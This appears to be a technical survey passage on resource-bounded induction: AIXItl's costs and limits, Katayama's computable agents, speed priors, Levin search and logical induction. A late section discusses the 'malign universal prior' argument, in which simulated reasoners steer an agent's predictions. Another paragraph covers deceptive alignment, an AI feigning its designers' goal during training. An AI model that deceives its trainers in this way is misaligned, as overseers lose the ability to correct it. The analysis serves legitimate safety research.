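The time in the first row is almost 3,000 times the age of the universe, even though its policies are only 100 bits long, about the length of a 12-letter word in a text file. The second row allows policies of one kilobyte, which is still far smaller than any serious chess program. Each additional bit doubles the time per cycle, so if computers doubled in speed every year, AIXItl could consider policies one bit longer each year.

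The setup happens only once, but Hutter concedes that it takes much longer than acting for any reasonable number of cycles. With l = 100 and l_P = 1,000, AIXItl would need about 10^268 cycles to spend as long acting as it spent on the setup. The proof limit l_P has to be well above l because a proof about a policy must contain a description of the policy.

### What the theorem leaves out

AIXItl ranks each policy by the proven lower limit it outputs on its own expected reward under ξ, so a mediocre policy with a proof of its quality ranks above a good policy without one. Suppose a chess program relies on rules that its designers found by trial and error. It may win nearly every game, yet have no way to calculate a positive lower limit. It can then output only 0, and AIXItl will prefer any policy with a positive limit.

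Hutter doubts that complex policies can produce good actions without some process of justification, but he admits that a policy might be unable to turn its justification into an estimate of V within a reasonable time. I think this admission matters more than the doubt, because a chess player's reasons for a move concern the position on the board, while V is an average over every environment program that fits the history. A policy's claims can also all be valid even if no proof of this exists, or if every proof is longer than l_P.

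AIXItl can also change policies in the middle of a plan. Hutter notes that a chess player usually finds it hard to continue someone else's game, so one policy may be unable to use a position that another has prepared. In the button example, suppose t is ten trillion and the exploring policy wins the first cycle with its claim of 0.175. The right button gives a reward of 1, so only B is left. In the second cycle the exploring policy runs out of time and its claim counts as 0, while another policy validly claims 0.025 for pressing the left button. AIXItl presses left and gets 0.4 instead of 1. If it always behaves like this, its own expected reward, measured in the same way as V, is 0.1375. This is less than the 0.150 that "left twice" would have earned, even though AIXItl acted on a claim at least as high as that policy's in both cycles. The theorem only compares claims made at the same moment,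 and doesn't guarantee that AIXItl will earn what the winning policy claimed.

The comparison also favors AIXItl in computing time. With l = 100 and t = 10^9, AIXItl spends about 10^39 steps per cycle to match policies that spend 10^9. The theorem does not cover a policy that spends 10^10 steps, so AIXItl is not the best agent for the time it actually takes.

### Where the prior comes in

With t at a billion, the time-limited mixture excludes the slow environment program B, in effect giving it a prior of zero, whereas AIXItl's definition of V still gives B its full weight of 1/16. In AIXItl, the time limit affects only how much of V a policy can account for.

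This can change what the agent does. Hutter points out that a short, slow program for the digits of pi may have a longer, faster equivalent. Suppose B has a 20-bit equivalent, B′, that prints the same percepts in a thousand steps. If a short enough proof shows that B and B′ always agree, a policy can run B′ and count the result at B's weight. The exploring policy can then claim 0.175 within a billion steps, and AIXItl presses the right button. The time-limited mixture could include B′ only at B′'s own weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million, so its agent would press the left button.

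AIXItl does not calculate a credence as an intermediate step. Given the history, ξ assigns probabilities of 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. A policy that has had time to run only A can establish that the programs that fit the history have a total weight of at least 1/8, but not that the total is 3/16, so it cannot calculate the 2/3. It acts as if every program it has not accounted for gave no reward. More computing time raises the claimed values towards V without changing the prior, so a dogmatic prior stays dogmatic however large t and l are.

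Encryption makes the gap between V and the claims very large. Hutter considers an agent that has to decrypt messages sent with RSA, a cipher whose public key is the product of two large primes. This is easy for AIXI, because "factor the key, then decrypt" is a short rule that takes little experience to learn, and AIXI has no limit on the time it spends factoring. AIXItl's computing time is limited, and Hutter says no practical setup time would be enough.

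*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game with a similar obstacle. In each round, the agent sees a 512-bit string h, presses button 0 or button 1, and then sees a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 hash is h. Button 1 always pays a dollar and button 0 pays nothing. The simplest environment programs that fit the history contain the current s and calculate h from it. SHA-512 is believed to be one-way, so a fast policy cannot find these programs before it has to act.

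The claim in the title doesn't seem to hold for Hutter's AIXItl if l is large enough for a policy to contain a 256-bit string. The candidate policies then include one for every possible s. Each can apply SHA-512 to its own string and count the matching environment programs only if the result is h. The policy with the right string can claim a much higher value than the others, and in the next round a different policy has the right string. This is the hard-coding problem again, except that AIXItl can identify the right hard-coded answer by running all of them, which takes more than 2^256 policy runs in every round.

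AIXItl presumably acts more and more like AIXI as all three limits grow. Hutter stated this as fact in his 2000 paper, but in 2003 wrote only that he expected it "in some sense". Wyeth and Hutter report that a later proof of convergence relies on the value being approximable from below, and that the result depends on the strength of the formal system in which AIXItl looks for proofs.

### Katayama's computable variants

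Katayama makes AIXI computable by changing the language in which the environment models are written. He lists three obstacles: the programs can run forever, there are infinitely many of them, and their combined values can have infinitely many digits. The time-limited mixture removes the first obstacle with its time limit t and the second with its length limit l. Katayama instead removes the first by using a programming language in which every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus, a notation for functions whose rules exclude endless loops. Programs in such a language can still simulate any Turing machine that has a fixed time limit.

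He then needs no limit on length. Suppose one cycle remains, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the programs examined so far contribute 0.50 to the value of the left button and 0.42 to the value of the right. If the remaining programs have a combined weight of 0.03, the right button can reach at most 0.45, so the agent can stop and press left. AIXI cannot always stop early, because a short program with a large weight may run forever without the agent learning whether it will contribute anything.

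Katayama proves that an agent of this kind can compute the value of each action to any precision. This is stronger than limit computability because the agent can bound the error in its current answer. Exact ties between actions are still an obstacle, as they were for AIXI. Leike and Hutter dealt with them by accepting a near-optimal action. Katayama lowers each program's weight by a tiny random fraction, for example less than one part in 2^64, and proves that the agent then finds the best action with probability 1. He calls this agent UCAI, for Unlimited Computable AI.

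Katayama's title describes his agents as more powerful than AIXItl, but in his argument he compares them with the time-limited mixture. UCAI covers more environments than that mixture but fewer than the prior that AIXItl uses to define V. We can construct a computable environment that UCAI misses by diagonalization: in cycle n, it runs the nth program in Katayama's language and prints a different percept from the one that program would print. This environment differs from every program in the language, so UCAI gives it a prior of zero.

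Katayama argues that a terminating language is enough for the real world, since an environment needs to do only a finite amount of work each cycle. That is plausible for physical environments, but it is an assumption about which environments exist, and it is part of UCAI's prior.

UCAI is also computable but not fast. It still considers every possible future, so Hutter's objection about chess applies to it, and Katayama gives no limit on its running time. He expects it to do better than AIXItl under a deadline because it can ignore long programs once the short ones have settled the choice. If time runs out, it picks at random among the actions still tied at the precision it has reached. Katayama says the time saved is unpredictable, so it is unclear whether UCAI has an advantage in practice.

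### Whether the constants make the result empty

Computer scientists usually state running times in O-notation, which leaves out constant factors. For given limits, 2^l is a constant because it does not grow with the number of cycles. *Goedel Machines* objects that this notation hides slowdowns typically far greater than 10^1,000, and *The New AI* similarly calls it "somewhat misleading". The objection is fair for any policy of useful size, since 2^l is already about 10^2,466 when l is 8,192 bits.

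Both papers propose a Gödel machine instead. It starts with an ordinary strategy and, while following it, searches for a proof that rewriting some part of its own code would increase its expected reward. When it finds one, it makes the change, even if that means replacing the proof searcher. AIXItl can't improve its proof searcher and has to finish its setup before it acts. A Gödel machine can act immediately, but it may keep its first strategy for a very long time if useful proofs are hard to find.

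Hutter calls the factor "unreasonably large" and thinks that a direct implementation is possible at best in toy environments. He was more hopeful in his 2000 paper because researchers had successfully applied Levin search, which solves problems by running all programs in parallel and has the same factor. But Levin search can stop once it finds a solution that it can check, so it is fast when a short, fast program solves the problem. AIXItl has to run all its policies in every cycle because a later one might have a higher claimed value.

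The factor of 2^l is large because AIXItl assumes so little about which policies are good. Picking one policy out of 2^l requires l bits of information, which AIXItl gets by trying every policy. Hutter suggests using better theorem provers or genetic algorithms to choose which policies to try, but expects that removing the factor without losing universality will be very difficult.

He also argues that the construction reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". Someone who already has a good policy and a proof of its claims gains nothing from AIXItl, since they could run the policy directly in t steps. The theorem matters when a good policy exists but nobody knows which one it is. In that case it guarantees that a finite search will find a claim at least as high as that policy's, although the search may take 10^2,475 steps per decision.

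## Priors that penalise running time

A speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it takes to produce the data. AIXItl, by contrast, limits computing time without changing its prior.

### Kt complexity and Levin search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined a program's length and running time into one cost. If a program p of |p| bits prints the string x after t(p, x) steps, its cost is |p| + log₂ t(p, x). The Kt complexity of x is the lowest cost of any program that prints it:

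Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time in steps, so doubling the running time raises the score as much as adding one bit to the program. For example, suppose programs A and B fit the same data. A has 10 bits and takes 2^40 steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second, so its score is 10 + 40 = 50. B has 30 bits and takes 2^10 steps, or about a microsecond, so its score is 30 + 10 = 40. If no other program that fits the data has a lower score, the data have a Kt complexity of 40.

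Unlike the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), Kt(x) is computable. A program that contains x and copies it out gives an upper limit on Kt(x). Only finitely many programs could give a lower value, and each would have to finish within a known number of steps, so all of them can be tested.

Levin search uses the same trade-off to look for programs. The searcher fixes a total of T steps and runs each program p for up to 2^−|p| × T of them. If no program produces an answer that passes a check, the searcher doubles T and starts again. The shares never add up to more than T, because no program is the beginning of another. A program that needs t steps gets enough time once T reaches 2^|p| × t, which is 2 to the power of its cost. Levin search therefore finds B in a round of 2^40 steps, which takes about 18 minutes, and A only in a round of 2^50 steps, which takes about 13 days.

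Levin search takes about 2^|p| times as long as any program p that solves the problem. *The New AI* describes two ways to reduce this factor. Hutter's search takes barely longer than the fastest program whose speed it can prove, but finding the proofs adds a fixed amount of time that may be enormous. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system that keeps the programs that solved earlier tasks, so that new programs can call them in a few symbols. In one experiment, the system spent about 0.3 days learning to print any number of ones followed by the same number of twos. It then used parts of that solution to change which programs it tried first, and within a few more days it found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, for any number of discs. The shortest solution for 30 discs takes more than a billion moves.

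### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He had already defined an alternative in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, using a random procedure called GUESS:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, allow 2^i steps.
2. Run the reference machine with an empty program tape. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply one and halve the allowance.
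3. Stop when the allowance runs out.

Schmidhuber's speed prior for x is the probability that the output of GUESS begins with x. A program's length counts twice in this probability. The coin has to spell out p, which has a probability of 2^−|p|. The allowance also has to leave t steps after |p| halvings, so it must start at 2^|p| × t or more, which has a probability of about 1 / (2^|p| × t). Multiplying the two gives

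S_Fast(x) ≈ the sum of 2^−2|p| / t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that this formula is correct up to a constant factor. They also propose a prior in which length counts only once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| / t(p, x) over the same programs.

Each term here is 2^−(ℓ + log₂ t), where ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is its running time, as in Levin's complexity measure. The three priors give programs A and B the following weights.

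| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^−10 | 2^−30 | 2^20 to 1 for A |
| S_Kt | 2^−50 | 2^−40 | 2^10 to 1 for B |
| Schmidhuber's S_Fast, up to a constant | 2^−60 | 2^−70 | 2^10 to 1 for A |

Under both speed priors, the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t, which Schmidhuber proposed as the basic requirement for such a prior. But the relative weight of A and B differs between the two priors by a factor of about a million. To make up for an extra bit of length, a program has to run twice as fast under S_Kt and four times as fast under S_Fast. B is 20 bits longer than A, so it would need to be 2^20 times faster to have the same weight as A under S_Kt, and 2^40 times faster under S_Fast. It is 2^30 times faster, so S_Kt favours B and S_Fast favours A. Both programs fit the data,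 so the data can't determine how to trade length against running time, and that choice has to be made as part of choosing the prior.

The reference machine also matters more than it does for the universal prior, where changing it multiplies probabilities by at most a constant factor. A machine with one tape can need the square of the steps that a machine with several tapes needs. If A took 2^80 steps and B took 2^20, S_Fast would favour B by 2^20 to 1 instead of favouring A, and S_Kt would favour B by 2^40 to 1. (A computer that runs every program twice as fast changes nothing, because the factor cancels out.)

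Speed priors can also change the odds between two programs that never make a wrong prediction. Suppose one program takes n² steps to print n bits, and another is 20 bits longer but takes only n steps. Under the universal prior, the odds stay at 2^20 to 1 in favour of the shorter program, but under S_Kt they are 2^20 to n, so the longer program becomes more probable after about a million bits. Filan and colleagues prove that in the long run only the fastest programs contribute noticeably to S_Kt, as Schmidhuber had shown for his own prior. The weight that slow programs lose becomes missing probability instead of passing to the other programs. In GUESS, this missing probability is the chance that the allowance runs out before the next bit appears.

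### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the data and takes n² steps for the first n bits. After a million bits it has taken about 2^40 steps, so S_Kt gives the data a probability of at least 2^−1,040. As with the universal prior, each mistake at least halves this probability, so the limit is 1,040 mistakes for S_Kt, compared with 1,000 for the universal prior. After a trillion bits, the limit for S_Kt is about 1,080, because it grows with the logarithm of the running time.

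Filan and colleagues extend this guarantee to random data. They require that some polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor, and they call such a source estimable in polynomial time. Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows the source, when each prediction can lose between 0 and 1. The extra loss from using S_Kt over n predictions is then at most

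2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than a constant times log n. The constant depends on the source. If D were 50 after a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the informed predictor would always guess heads and make about 250,000 mistakes. The predictor using S_Kt would make at most about 7,200 more. For any estimable source, the extra loss per prediction tends to zero.

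The proof doesn't work for Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, because that prior counts program length twice. If μ(x) is the true probability of the data x, the proof shows that S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial, but only that S_Fast(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For deterministic data, μ(x) is 1, so squaring makes no difference, and S_Fast also makes only logarithmically many mistakes on sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. For n tosses of a fair coin, however, squaring turns 2^−n into 2^−2n, so the bound would allow S_Fast to lose an extra bit on every toss.

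S_Fast may still predict random data well, and the proof may just be too weak to show it. Filan and colleagues suspect that it doesn't predict well, but leave the question open. As a rough illustration, if S_Fast gave strings probabilities exactly proportional to μ(x)², it would weight heads to tails as 9 to 1 for the coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Scaled up to add to 1, these weights give a 90% forecast for heads. S_Fast would correctly favour heads, but with too much confidence.

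Both priors are computable to any desired relative precision, unlike the universal prior, but neither is quick to compute.

| | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on polynomial-time sequences | At most a constant times log n | At most a constant times log n |
| Guarantee for random data from an estimable source | Extra loss per prediction tends to zero | Open |
| Time to compute for any string of n bits | Doubly exponential at most, not polynomial | Exponential at most, not polynomial |
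| Time to compute on a polynomial-time sequence | Exponential at most | Polynomial |

The upper limits come from running a version of Levin search and stopping once the remaining programs can't add much. For S_Fast, this takes roughly 2^(2n) steps in the worst case, ignoring smaller factors. At a billion steps a second, that is about 18 minutes for a string of 20 bits and about 36 years for one of 30 bits. S_Kt needs many more steps, on the order of 2^(2^n), because long programs that finish quickly could still add up to a noticeable amount. For a string of ten bits, that is 2^1,024 steps.

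Filan and colleagues use the diagonal argument to show that no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time. If one could, a sequence that makes the prior's every prediction wrong could also be printed in polynomial time. But the prior must predict any sequence printed that fast with few mistakes, which is a contradiction.

Even the most encouraging entry in the table can require a large amount of computation. Suppose a 30-bit program prints one bit per step. The method in the proof needs on the order of 10^34 steps or more to compare the two possible continuations of the program's first 1,000 output bits under S_Fast. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would take hundreds of millions of years.

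A predictor can run in polynomial time if it is less general. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed one for sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within a polynomial time limit while reading only a logarithmic amount of its code. The user has to choose the limits in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover sources that exceed them. S_Kt covers every polynomial without such a choice, so it can't run in polynomial time itself.

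These results also show that a speed prior does not describe a reasoner with little computing time. On the output of the pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, the universal prior loses at most about 2,128 bits. If the generator needs 1,000 steps for each bit, S_Kt loses at most 30 bits more over the first million bits, while a forecaster that can't search the seeds loses about a million. The generator runs fast given the seed, so its running time hardly lowers its weight. Finding the seed takes much longer, but the prior doesn't count that time.

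### Whether nature favours fast programs

Schmidhuber offers the speed prior as a claim about the world. He assumes that a machine with limited resources computes everything we observe. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes in parallel by the fastest method, which divides time among programs much as Levin search does. An observer in one of these universes doesn't know how long the run will last. If long runs are less likely than short ones, the observer should expect to live in a universe that is quick to compute. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that no physical evidence contradicts the assumption that a finite program could compute the universe's whole history.

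The prior leads to unusual predictions about physics. The probability that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^−n, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute. Events that seem random, such as neutron decay, would come from a fast pseudorandom generator that physicists could try to discover. Large quantum computers would not work well, because simulating them would take too many resources.

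*The New AI* concedes that the prediction about randomness could be confirmed but might not be refutable within any time fixed in advance. If the generator is secure, physicists could learn very little from a failed search. Quantum computing offers a better test, because a large quantum computer that solved problems far beyond the reach of any classical machine would count against the prior.

Schmidhuber's argument depends on a resource limit outside the universe, which nobody has observed. Even if such a limit exists, it doesn't imply that the probability of a long computation falls as 1/t rather than as 1/t² or 1/√t. Our physical theories also aren't especially quick to compute. The rules of quantum mechanics are short, but a classical computer that tracks the state of 300 two-state particles directly needs 2^300 numbers. S_Kt would penalise a program that works this way by about 300 bits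 relative to an equally long program that is fast but wrong. If each measurement provided one bit of evidence against the fast program, about 300 measurements would offset this penalty. A speed prior would therefore delay the discovery of quantum mechanics without preventing it, but the delay is only sensible if fast programs are more likely to be true.

The alternative is to treat running time as a limit on the agent, without changing the weights of its hypotheses. Suppose an agent knows that A and B are the only programs that fit its data, but has time to run only B, which predicts that the next bit is 1. If it uses the universal prior, almost all its credence is in A, whose prediction it doesn't know, so it should assign a probability of about 1/2 to a 1. If it uses S_Kt, it has a credence of about 99.9% in B and is nearly certain of a 1. That confidence is justified if faster programs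 are more likely to be true. Otherwise, the agent has treated A as unlikely just because A takes too long for it to run.

An agent can prefer to run fast programs without considering them more probable. Levin search allocates time to programs by length alone, yet it finds B long before A. An agent with the universal prior can use B's predictions provisionally, then favour A by 2^20 to 1 once it finds A. An agent with S_Kt continues to favour B even after it has run both programs and knows what each predicts.

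### Limiting the predictor

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has asked what the correct resource-bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction is. In his formulation, the time limit applies to the predictor. An environment is a program E that answers each question n with a bit. The predictor receives E's code and n, and gives a probability that the answer is 1. It has all the information that determines the answer, but it may not have time to run E.

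For question n, the predictor may take on the order of A(n)² steps, where A is a fast-growing function. Garrabrant compares it with every predictor that takes on the order of A(n) steps. The extra time lets the slower predictor run many of the faster ones and learn which do well. How hard this is depends on how soon it learns the answers to earlier questions.

| Environment | Feedback | Progress when Garrabrant set out the problem |
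|---|---|---|
| Answers question n within A(n+1) steps | The predictor can compute all earlier answers before each forecast | Almost completely solved |
| Always answers, with no time limit known in advance | An answer may arrive long after the predictor has had to forecast many later ones | Much harder; one of the most valuable properties is provably unattainable |
| Sometimes never answers | Only forecasts of questions that E answers count | Unclear how much harder |

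For example, let A(10) be a million and A(11) be 10^18. In the easiest setting, the answer to question 10 may take up to 10^18 steps. The predictor has 10^12 steps when it forecasts that answer, but it has 10^36 when it reaches question 11 and can then check how well each rival did. The hardest setting includes mathematics, since E can search for a proof of the nth mathematical sentence or of its negation, answer 1 if it proves the sentence and 0 if it proves the negation, and run forever if neither proof exists.

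Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, also keeps running time separate from program length. His work-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest input with which a given system can reach a required result within w units of work. If A and B are the only programs that produce the data, the complexity of the data is 30 bits for budgets of at least 2^10 but fewer than 2^40 steps, and 10 bits for budgets of 2^40 steps or more. This describes the trade-off at each budget without converting steps into bits.

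Sunehag gives an example in which the exchange rate happens to be the same as Levin's. A procedure searches for a hidden string of n bits by testing, in order, every string that begins with a given hint. If n is 40 and the hidden string comes last, the procedure needs 2^40 tests with no hint and 2^10 with a 30-bit hint, so each bit of the hint halves the work. Between A and B, though, 20 extra bits reduce the work by a factor of 2^30, or a factor of about 2.8 per bit. A different search method might not need the hint.

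Work-bounded complexity also depends on the system's stored knowledge. A chess program with a table of solved endgames can judge a position with much less work than it could without the table, although building the table may have taken a lot of computing. Like epiplexity, work-bounded complexity therefore depends on the observer, but it applies to a single task instead of an average over possible data. An agent that knew the work-bounded complexity of every hypothesis would still need a prior, because this complexity isn't a probability.

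### Reasoners inside short programs

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because it gives weight to short programs however slow they are. Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* criticises it. The argument has four steps:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule, shows how much can develop from very few instructions.
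2. Some of these universes contain reasoners with preferences.
3. The reasoners work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe's output affects its predictions.
4. They make this output match an agent's observations until an important moment, and then continue it in a way that leads the agent to do what they want.

The limit on the universal prior's total error does not rule this out, because it doesn't determine when the errors occur. The reasoners would save their wrong prediction for when it mattered most. But they would need a program short enough to compete with the ordinary explanation of the data, and nobody knows how the two lengths compare.

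A speed penalty may help, but this again depends on the exchange rate between program length and running time. Suppose the ordinary explanation is a program of 600 bits that takes 2^200 steps, and the reasoners' universe is a program of 500 bits that takes 2^350 steps. The universal prior favours the reasoners by 2^100 to 1. S_Kt favours the ordinary explanation by 2^50 to 1, while Schmidhuber's prior favours the reasoners by 2^50 to 1. A speed penalty also lowers the weight of the ordinary explanation, which may have to simulate a universe to predict what one agent in it will see.

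*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the reasoners couldn't work out what to do. They live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate agents that use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would probably favour fast programs and give little weight to a universe as slow as theirs. The reasoners could therefore influence only the universal prior, whose results they couldn't predict. If the substitute's hypotheses included the reasoners' own universe, they would also have to simulate a copy of themselves. The simulation would run slower than they do, so their own output might already be fixed by the time it reached the decision they wanted to influence.

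In the discussion of that post, one commenter argues that reasoners can influence a process without simulating it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government will trust, and use this to get more attention, without simulating the government. The post's author accepts that such rough knowledge might be enough, but says that supporters of the argument haven't shown that it is. Another point in the replies is that practical methods of prediction need not favour fast programs, since physicists accept theories that take very long to compute. Both points weaken the objection, but neither shows that reasoners could find a particular agent's decision and predict it accurately enough to profit.

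*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* includes a story about how reasoners might suspect that they had this influence. A very long-lived civilisation discovers that its laws of physics are extremely simple in one particular model of computation, perhaps a Turing machine with 22 states. Its universe would then have a large weight in the universal prior of anyone who used that model as a reference machine. In the story, however, the agents using the prior would more likely have chosen a different model, in which the same universe could need a much longer program.

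*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues its own goal but behaves during training as if it had the goal its designers intended. Such a system has to represent both goals while it does its task, so a strong penalty on running time might favour systems without the extra reasoning. The post's rebuttal is that when the tasks are varied enough, training may favour a fast system that learns how to solve each new task for itself. If that system looks for the simplest solutions, it will again favour short programs, and deception may return.

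## Probabilities for mathematical statements not yet settled

A speed prior changes the probabilities of programs, but an agent that uses one must still assign probabilities to claims it has not had time to check, such as "this program will print a 1". Coherence allows only 0 or 1 for such claims. Philosophers first tried to relax this requirement. Later theories test whether an agent's credences do well over a long series of questions.

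### Relaxing coherence

In 1967 Hacking proposed that coherence should depend only on what the agent has worked out. An agent that hasn't yet tried to factor 437 may have a credence of 0.7 in "437 is prime", even though arithmetic implies that this is false. Once it works out that 19 times 23 is 437, its credence must drop to 0. An opponent who already knew the product could have won money from the agent, but on this view the loss doesn't show that the agent was irrational, because it couldn't have foreseen the loss from what it had worked out.

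Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, object that a rule of this kind doesn't determine which probabilities an agent should assign before it finds the proof. About one in six numbers of this size is prime, so an agent that knows nothing else about 437 should probably start with a probability near 0.16 that it is prime. Hacking's rule also permits 0.01 and 0.99, and an agent can satisfy it without ever working anything out.

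In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber responded to a puzzle about old evidence by suggesting that agents should treat an implication as a fact they can learn. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it. Physicists already had a credence of 1 in the anomaly, so conditionalizing on it could not change their credence in the theory. Yet they took the explanation as strong evidence for the theory. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes the puzzle as one about the "new explanation of common knowledge".

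Garber's solution is to add a sentence I, "T implies E", and let the agent be uncertain about it. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in T. She thinks that I has a probability of 0.6 if T is true and 0.1 if T is false, since a false theory could easily have implied a different orbit. When she finishes the calculation and learns I, she gets

P(T | I) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

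The calculation has tripled her credence in T without any new observation. But this result depends on the values 0.6 and 0.1, and Garber's rules require little more than that E is true whenever T and I both are. A physicist who gave I the same probability whether T is true or false would not change her credence in T after the calculation.

Garber's agent must still be omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which is too much to require of a limited agent. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every combination of sentences built with these words, whether it is true in all cases.

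In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman limited the coherence requirement to a chosen set of sentences. Suppose an agent considers only "the trillionth digit of pi is 7", "the trillionth digit of pi is odd", and sentences built from these two. Its credence in the first must not exceed its credence in the second, so credences of 0.1 and 0.5 are acceptable. The agent can ignore the huge number of intermediate results in the calculation that settles the digit, because they lie outside the set.

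It is hard to decide which results belong in the set. Suppose someone adds the intermediate results one at a time, each following from the earlier ones by an obvious step. Each addition looks reasonable, but once the last one is in the set, coherence forces the agent's credence in "the digit is 7" to 0 or 1. Even with the small set, credences of 0.9 and 0.95 are as coherent as 0.1 and 0.5.

Seidenfeld and colleagues' measures of incoherence have a similar gap, because under them a probability of 1/2 for a pseudorandom bit is no better than a confident guess. A theory needs a further test to explain why 10% is a better credence than 90% that a remote digit of pi has a particular value.

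### The Benford test

A test that only requires an agent's credences to reach the truth eventually is too easy to pass. An agent can give every statement a credence of 0, search through all proofs, and raise a statement's credence to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, the agent will be right about every statement that has a proof or a disproof, but it will be certain that each theorem is false until it finds the proof. An agent could also pass while being certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, as long as it corrects itself after running the program.

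Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, therefore ask for good probabilities within a time limit. Their example is a sequence that grows very fast. The first number is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is ever likely to know the first digit of this third number.

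All these numbers are powers of 3, and mathematicians have proved how often powers of 3 begin with each digit. A power of 3 begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2. These logarithms are log₁₀ 3, 2 log₁₀ 3, 3 log₁₀ 3 and so on, and their fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the long run, the proportion of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is therefore log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Six of the first twenty do. This is an example of Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring collections of numbers.

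A program passes the Benford test if it keeps to a time limit and the probability it assigns to "the nth number in the sequence begins with a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) as n grows. The test assumes that the fast-growing sequence follows Benford's law and that no fast program can find a useful pattern in its first digits. If a fast program could pick out a subset of the sequence in which half the numbers begin with a 1, 0.301 would no longer be the best forecast for those numbers.

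A program could pass by having 0.301 written into it. The generalised test rules this out by covering every sequence of statements that looks like flips of a biased coin. Let p be the coin's probability of "true". Any fast program may try to beat the coin by selecting some of the statements. If the program has k bits, and r is the proportion of truths among the first m statements it selects, then

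|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m

must hold for some constant c that works for all such programs. Real coin flips satisfy this condition with probability 1. The limit is looser for long programs because there are more of them, and some will select a lucky run by chance.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes the generalised test. To forecast a statement, it looks for a class of similar statements and uses the proportion of its settled statements that are true. Most statements belong to many classes, so the algorithm checks each candidate probability against a set of short programs, each of which picks out its own class containing the statement. The candidate passes a check if some simple class overlaps with the program's class and the proportion of true statements in the overlap is close to the candidate. The algorithm outputs the candidate whose worst result across these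 checks is best.

If the time limit for settling statement number N is T(N) steps, the algorithm takes on the order of T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N) steps. For N = 1,000, the factor N⁴ alone is a trillion. The algorithm's credence in a provable statement approaches 1 as the statement reappears with more and more double negations in front of it. But the algorithm may never settle on a credence for a statement that has neither a proof nor a disproof. In 2015, it was an open question whether any program could pass the generalised test and also approach a coherent set of credences.

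### Logical induction

Logical induction, which appeared the next year, combines good early forecasts with coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent announces a price for shares in each sentence and must buy or sell any number of them at that price, so a price of 30 cents represents a credence of 0.3.

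The market runs for infinitely many days. Each day, a slow process adds theorems to a list. For example, the list on day n might hold every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent sees the list and announces that day's prices.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs a trading strategy, which turns the prices so far into an order to buy or sell. The program must run in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer on later days.

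Deciding whether a trader is beating the market requires valuing shares in sentences that are not yet settled. Logical induction considers every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the list of sentences proved so far and with the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives one plausible value for the trader's net holdings. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

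Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" has a price of 50 cents every day and appears on the list on day 100. A trader buys one share a day. By day 99 it has spent $49.50, all of which it would lose if the sentence were false. From day 100, every plausible assignment makes the sentence true, and the trader's worth rises by 50 cents a day forever, so it has exploited the market. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss does not exploit the market, because there is no limit to how much he might lose.

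Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither A nor B has a proof, but "A or B" does. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list of proved sentences, at least one of the two must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

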